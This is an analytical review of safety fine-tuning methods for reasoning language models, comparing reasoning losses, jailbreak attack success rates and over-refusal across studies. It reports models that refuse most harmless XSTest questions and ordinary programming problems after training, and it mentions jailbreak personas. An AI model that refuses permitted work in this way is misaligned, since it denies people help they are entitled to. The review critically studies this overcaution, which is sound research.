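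The LiveCodeBench scores are more suggestive of a loss because they fell at all five model sizes, which would happen about once in 32 tries if training had no effect. HumanEval scores also fell at four of five sizes after training on STAR-1, while RealSafe-R1's MATH-500 scores rose at four of five. Training may harm programming more than mathematics, but SafeKey's HumanEval scores rose slightly at two sizes and stayed level at the third.

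### SafeKey's choice of tests

Zhou and colleagues report that SafeKey models had a higher average score on HumanEval, MATH-500 and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro than the same models without safety training. The gain was 1.7 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.4 points at both 8 and 14 billion, for a mean of 0.8 points. Each of the three changes has a standard error of more than a point, so the evidence for a gain is no stronger than the evidence for STAR-1's loss.

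SafeKey's three benchmarks also leave out AIME and GPQA, where s1.1-32B lost the most accuracy after training on SafeChain. A method could therefore damage the longest and hardest reasoning and still score well on these three.

Plain SFT on the same 1,915 examples did about as well, with a mean gain of 1.0 points. STAR-1's own results on these three benchmarks, at the same three sizes, show a mean loss of 1.3 points. One difference is that Zhou's group included the 915 harmless examples. Wang's group found that adding them to STAR-1 raised average reasoning accuracy from 56.3% to 57.2% across two models, which, going by their scores, are the 7- and 8-billion-parameter ones. Those models averaged 58.4% before safety training, and all these differences are within the margin of error.

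### Over-refusal

The rise in over-refusal is far outside the margin of error. After RealSafe-R1 training, the share of XSTest's harmless questions with which the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model fully complied fell from 90.0% to 9.6%. At 32 billion parameters, full compliance fell from 94.0% to 79.2%, and one of the questions the trained model refused was "How do I best execute a risky plan?" Zhang and colleagues call this a "slight increase in refusals on safe inputs", which greatly understates the change in the 7-billion-parameter model.

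The next table puts the papers' results on the scale Wang's group used, which counts a partial refusal as half an answer. Each cell gives the score on the harmless questions before and after training. The middle column shows Zhou's plain SFT on STAR-1 with the harmless examples.

| Parameters | RealSafe-R1 | STAR-1 with harmless examples | SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 80.2 → 23.2 | – | – |
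| 7 billion | 90.8 → 10.4 | 94.4 → 77.2 | 94.4 → 70.4 |
| 8 billion | 92.0 → 60.6 | 96.8 → 82.6 | 96.8 → 78.2 |
| 14 billion | 94.6 → 75.6 | 97.4 → 87.4 | 97.4 → 83.2 |
| 32 billion | 94.6 → 80.2 | – | – |

The smallest fall in the table is 10 points, and the standard errors are at most about 3. Scores fall 4 to 7 points further with SafeKey than with plain SFT on the same data, so part of SafeKey's extra safety comes with extra refusals of harmless requests.

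RealSafe-R1's figures also show how over-refusal can inflate a safety score. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model fully refused 98.0% of XSTest's harmful prompts and 88.8% of its harmless ones, a gap of 9 points, down from 27 before training. The model became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, even though its safety scores are among the best in the paper. The 32-billion-parameter model improved, with its gap widening from 22 points to 62.

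Zhang's group suggests that the absence of harmless requests from the training data may be the cause, and STAR-1's results support this. With STAR-1 alone, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models averaged 68.9% on the harmless XSTest questions. Adding the 915 harmless examples raised that to 78.1% but lowered the rate of safe responses by 3.7 points. Zhou's group measured an average of 95.6% for the same two models before any safety training, so the added examples recovered only about a third of the loss. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) independently tested the 7-billion-parameter STAR-1 model and also found that over-refusal rose, from 1.6% to 36.4%.

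Much lower rates are possible. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts but most requests in harmful test sets.

Whether over-refusal counts as part of the safety tax depends partly on how the tax is defined. *ThinkSafe* separates over-refusal from reasoning loss, including XSTest in its safety average but not in its reasoning average. This separation makes sense because training on harmless requests can reduce over-refusal but would not necessarily repair damaged reasoning. But a developer deciding whether to use one of these methods has to consider both, because a model that keeps its AIME scores but refuses most harmless questions containing alarming words has still become less useful.

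Zhou and colleagues reply that borderline requests are "relatively rare in real-world applications", so mathematics, coding and language understanding are better measures of a model's usefulness. Rarity alone is a weak argument, since jailbreaks are presumably rare too and SafeKey is designed to stop them. A successful jailbreak may do much more harm than a needless refusal, but that is a different argument, based on harm rather than frequency.

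The reply also depends on the extra refusals being limited to borderline requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested other safety methods on 500 harmless requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. It found that models trained with R2D, an existing method, often refused substantially more of these requests than the untrained models did, and that models trained with its own method still refused a noticeable share in some settings. Zhou's group tested over-refusal only on XSTest, so it is unclear whether SafeKey has the same problem.

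## What happened when others reused the data, and why do the results differ?

Several groups have trained models on STAR-1, usually as a baseline for a new method. They report reasoning losses ranging from none to 17 points. How hard each group trained its model probably explains more of that range than where the training text came from, but none of the experiments cleanly separates the two.

### The outside tests

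The 17-point loss comes from *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, by Xie and colleagues. They trained s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the Georgia Tech group's main test model, on STAR-1's 1,000 examples. Safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.4%, averaged over JBB-Behaviors, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. Average accuracy on GPQA, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) fell from 57.8% to 40.7%. The model refused none of XSTest's harmless questions before training and about half of them afterwards.

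The MMLU-Pro scores in that average look unreliable. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7%, half the 57.4% of the ordinary chat model it was built from. After safety training it scored 11.0%, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing, since most questions have ten options. Leaving out MMLU-Pro hardly changes the loss, though. The average of the other three tests falls from 67.4% to 50.6%.

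In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found no overall loss in reasoning performance. They trained the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model on STAR-1, and its average on GPQA, MATH-500 and two years of AIME stayed at 54.5%. The average for Qwen3-8B rose from 67.7% to 68.1%. They emphasise that the R1-distilled model's GPQA score fell from 49.2% to 47.5%, but that is a difference of only about three questions. Their own method also lowered Qwen3-8B's GPQA score by 1.2 points.

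*ThinkSafe*, by Lee, Park and colleagues, covers the most models. They trained every model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and sampled eight answers to each reasoning question. Each cell below gives the average percentage of harmful responses on StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and HarmBench (another set of harmful requests), then the change in average accuracy on AIME, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA. The last column shows their method, which trains each model on its own output.

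| Model | Before | STAR-1 | SafeKey | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5 billion | 67.0 | 63.1 / −1.6 | 59.9 / −1.9 | 55.9 / +3.5 |
| R1-distilled, 7 billion | 57.9 | 49.9 / −1.0 | 41.7 / −1.3 | 39.2 / +0.4 |
| R1-distilled, 8 billion | 52.0 | 14.1 / −3.2 | 25.1 / −4.8 | 24.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 62.6 | 48.4 / −3.3 | 54.2 / −2.9 | 37.4 / −1.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 46.6 | 30.6 / +0.2 | 38.0 / −2.2 | 22.5 / −0.5 |
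| Qwen3, 4 billion | 29.8 | 24.9 / +0.2 | 22.8 / +1.4 | 5.8 / +2.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 26.0 | 18.3 / +2.5 | 20.2 / +2.8 | 5.6 / +2.3 |

The gains at 8 billion parameters most likely arose because any further training made the model present its answers in a form the scoring program could read, rather than because its reasoning improved. Qwen3-8B's GPQA score rose by 7.1 points after training on STAR-1, but by 8.7 after training on a version of DirectRefusal, which contains no reasoning to learn from. Lee's group measured 50.7% for the model before this training, while Jia and colleagues measured 59.5%.

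The loss is clearer on AIME. Scores fell for six of the seven models after STAR-1, by 3.5 points on average, and for all seven after SafeKey, by 5.0. Each score comes from 240 attempts, so the sampling error in those averages is at most 1.7 points. SafeKey's loss on these 30 problems is hard to attribute to sampling error, while STAR-1's is borderline. SafeKey's own evaluation did not include AIME.

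*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* tested RealSafe-R1's method of generating data, though none of these groups retrained a model on the RealSafe-R1 dataset itself. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 the RealSafe instruction with new harmful requests, kept 1,000 safe responses and added 100 harmless examples. Across four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters trained on this data, average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME and LiveCodeBench changed by −0.9 to +2.1 points. The average success rate of attacks fell from 52–63% to 7–15%.

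Over-refusal rose to only 4.7% to 6.7%, far below the rates for RealSafe-R1 itself. The harmless training examples probably helped, but both they and the test questions came from XSTest, so this result is weak evidence about how the models handle other harmless requests.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* found that the 7-billion-parameter STAR-1 model refused every openly stated harmful request but gave unsafe answers 45% of the time when it had to infer the harmful aim. The rate was 66% without STAR-1 training, so the training still helped.

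All of these papers except that last study propose a competing training method, so the researchers had little incentive to find the best settings for STAR-1. Xie's co-authors also include Tiansheng Huang, who was lead author on *Safety Tax*. Both facts are reasons to look closely at the settings behind the largest loss, though neither makes the results wrong.

### Does the distribution gap explain the losses?

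Xie and colleagues blame the distribution gap, the difference between the text a model is trained on and the text it would itself produce. DeepSeek-R1 wrote STAR-1's traces, so by this explanation they should do more damage to models that were not distilled from R1.

To test the idea, Xie's group had s1.1-7B rewrite the training data in its own words before training on it. They kept the original text wherever the rewrite ran too long or commented on the task of rewriting. With 600 DirectRefusal examples, accuracy, apparently on MATH-500, rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. On s1.1-32B, rewriting DirectRefusal reduced the average loss from 21.4 points to 8.3.

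These effects are large, but the distribution gap may not be their cause. Rewriting also replaces DirectRefusal's one fixed trace with varied ones. The experiment is also noisy. Two runs that both seem to have used 600 original examples scored 16.4% and 29.0%.

Xie's group also report that reasoning fell as the distribution shifted. They measured the shift by comparing the trained model's answers to MATH-500 problems with the original model's. A model that gets worse at mathematics will write different answers whatever the cause, so this correlation is close to circular.

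STAR-1 is the harder test for the theory, because its traces are already varied and several paragraphs long. Rewriting them recovered only 3.4 points of the 17-point loss.

*ThinkSafe* has better evidence for the gap. Lee's group used the same method to generate safety data with Qwen3-1.7B and with the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, then trained each model on the other's data. Reasoning scores fell in both, by 22.6 points in Qwen3-1.7B. The R1-distilled model is the weaker reasoner, so poor-quality text may account for some of that drop, but this doesn't explain why the R1-distilled model also got worse when trained on the stronger model's data. A second swap, between Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, also lowered reasoning scores in both.

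The STAR-1 results in the same paper, however, don't fit the theory. R1-distilled models should have lost the least from training on R1's traces, but they lost 1.9 points on average, while the Qwen3 models lost only 0.1. Lee's group also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a model. For Qwen3-1.7B, STAR-1 had a perplexity of 7.35 and the model's own safety data 1.55, yet the model lost no points after training on STAR-1.

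*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* presents another difficulty. GPT-4o belongs to a different family from all four models in that study, but training on its short traces lowered reasoning scores by 1.1 points on average, compared with 2.1 for the longer traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote under the study's improved instruction.

Unfamiliar text may do serious damage only in large amounts, which would reconcile these results. The swap experiment used SafeChain's 40,000 prompts, and three passes over them take about 15,000 weight updates at Lee's batch size. Training on STAR-1 takes about 625. If this explanation is right, a small dataset protects reasoning mainly because training on it takes fewer updates.

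The gap may matter more for safety than for reasoning. On AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions scored from 0 to 1, training on STAR-1 raised the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model's score by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues found that STAR-1's text was less predictable to Granite. Granite also started out safer and had less room to improve, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because the R1-distilled model ended with a higher score.

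### Learning rate, answer limits and the choice of model

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Xie and colleagues, whose test showed the largest loss, used 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times STAR-1's rate. Jia and colleagues, whose test showed no loss, used 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of Xie's rate. Their batch size also gives about 20 updates, half as many as STAR-1, although they describe their settings as the ones STAR-1 recommends. An excessive learning rate would also explain why s1.1-7B still lost 13.7 points when it trained on its own rewriting of STAR-1.

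The two groups also trained different models, so the learning rate can't explain the whole difference. s1.1-7B learned to reason from about 1,000 examples, compared with roughly 800,000 for the R1-distilled models. Those 1,000 traces also came from DeepSeek-R1, so STAR-1's style should not be especially unfamiliar to s1.1-7B. Reasoning learned from so few examples may simply be easier to overwrite. That would fit the Georgia Tech results, in which SafeChain did far more damage to s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B, another model trained on very few examples, than to the R1-distilled model. None of these papers tests this idea. Training s1.1-7B on STAR-1 at STAR-1's own learning rate would be a first test that needs little compute.

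Xie's group also limited each trace and its answer to a combined 5,000 tokens (word fragments), while Jia's and Lee's groups allowed about 32,000. The short limit cuts off long solutions and lowers scores, but Xie's group applied it when testing models both before and after training. STAR-1's traces are short, so training on them should make a model less likely to reach the limit.

Refusals may account for more of the loss. After training on rewritten STAR-1 data, s1.1-7B scored 7.6% on MMLU-Pro, which is worse than guessing and suggests that many responses contained no usable answer. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) mentions that its fully fine-tuned DirectRefusal models often refused ordinary programming problems. Some of the apparent damage to reasoning may therefore be over-refusal that has spread to mathematics and code. The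 models would still be less useful, but adding harmless examples to the training data might fix this.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and learns a correction,

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The number $r$, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can have. At rank 1, training adjusts only $d + k$ numbers instead of $d \times k$.

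Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared full fine-tuning with rank-1 LoRA on R1-distilled models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using DirectRefusal as the training data and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but greatly weakened their reasoning. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe on StrongREJECT and BeaverTails and kept reasoning close to its original level, with slight drops for the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME and the 14-billion-parameter model on programming. Because the learning rate was the same, this is good evidence that restricting the update itself helps preserve reasoning.

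Their explanation is that refusing takes a change in only a few directions, while reasoning depends on many. In a simplified linear model, they prove that full fine-tuning on a new task erases an unrelated old one. With LoRA, the loss on the old task is at most about

$$C\,\frac{r - r_s}{D},$$

where $r_s$ is the rank that the safety task needs, $D$ measures how many directions the old task uses, and $C$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The proof assumes that $r$ is at least $r_s$. Whether reasoning really has a large $D$ is a plausible guess that they don't measure.

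LoRA doesn't always avoid the tax. Lee's group used it with a version of DirectRefusal, at rank 32 and on different parts of the network, and the 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled model still lost 4.7 points. LoRA can also appear to avoid the tax because it has had little effect on the model. After LoRA training on STAR-1, the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model still gave harmful responses to 47.9% of StrongREJECT prompts. It refused 2.4% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 36.4% for the original STAR-1 model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks or over-refusal.

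### Training a model on its own output

*ThinkSafe* trains the model on its own responses instead of an outside teacher's. Lee's group began each harmful prompt with a sentence telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. They collected these responses, along with the model's ordinary responses to harmless requests, and discarded any that Llama Guard judged unsafe. They then deleted the added sentence and trained the model on the remaining examples.

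The argument for this uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given request, let $p$ be the model's original distribution over responses, $\alpha$ the probability that one of those responses is safe, and $p^+$ the distribution of its safe responses alone. If every response in the training distribution $q$ is safe, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^+).$$

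The first term is the minimum divergence needed to make the model safe. The second is the extra divergence from training on text that differs from the model's own safe responses, and it is zero only when $q = p^+$. The added sentence shifts the responses somewhat, so ThinkSafe doesn't bring the second term to zero on harmful requests. The paper also acknowledges that KL divergence alone doesn't determine benchmark accuracy.

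ThinkSafe's results are still good. It had the lowest harmful rate on six of the seven models in the table, and reasoning scores changed by between −1.0 and +3.5 points. On Qwen3-32B, harmful responses fell from 25.8% to 6.0%, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 82.9%, and refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 1.6% to 4.4%. None of these papers trains a model above 32 billion parameters, although DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1-distilled model is freely available.

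Xie and colleagues got a similar result by combining rewritten DirectRefusal data with LoRA and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. s1.1-7B gave 98.7% safe responses, and its reasoning average rose from 57.8% to 59.2%. The same settings with the original data left all three safety scores exactly the same, so that run seems not to have taken effect and is a poor comparison.

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output. Jia and colleagues used STAR-1's requests without its responses, and a separate reward model scored the answers that the model generated. The 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model's AttaQ safety score rose from 0.37 to 0.78, slightly above the 0.76 from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and its reasoning average rose by 1.4 points. Qwen3-8B's reasoning average rose by 0.8 points. Jia and colleagues did not test over-refusal or targeted jailbreaks.

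Jia's group suggest that SFT harms reasoning by making a model too certain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where it might otherwise try another approach. SFT reduced uncertainty at these words more than reinforcement learning did on AIME problems, but the SFT model's AIME scores had not fallen, so these results don't show that the reduced uncertainty harms reasoning.

The drawback of reinforcement learning is its long training time. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee's group found that it improved reasoning slightly but took 21.3 hours, while ThinkSafe took about 3 hours and made the model safer.

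### What ten examples can teach

Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on ten examples from STAR-1. Safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.2%, almost the same as with all 1,000. With ten examples from DirectRefusal, the rate was 89.3%. Ten requests are too few to teach the model what is harmful, so it must already have known most of this, and training mainly taught it to refuse.

The model learned to refuse far too much, rejecting 69.8% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on ten STAR-1 examples. The contents of the data clearly affected this rate. With R1-ACT, another small safety dataset, the model refused 56.2% of harmless questions after training on ten harmful examples, but 18.8% after training on the full set of 959, which includes 100 harmless examples. Xie's group did not publish reasoning scores for the ten-example models, so it is unknown whether so little training avoids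 the safety tax.

Long deliberation about policy may not be necessary either. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on average after training on traces that filled in a fixed template of harm categories, and 5.7% after training on the best long traces. Training without any traces hurt the larger models' reasoning much more. The 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled model's MATH-500 score, for example, fell from 92.2% to 52.2%.

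Training on long traces can even weaken safety. In some traces, DeepSeek-R1 rejects the harmful request but hesitates over the harmless-looking story around it, such as a persona assigned by a jailbreak prompt. With the training set held at 250 examples, removing both these traces and other risky ones cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. Removing only the other risky ones didn't help.

These findings make it less surprising that 1,000 examples can restore safety. They also weaken the argument that STAR-1 works because its traces cite written policies.
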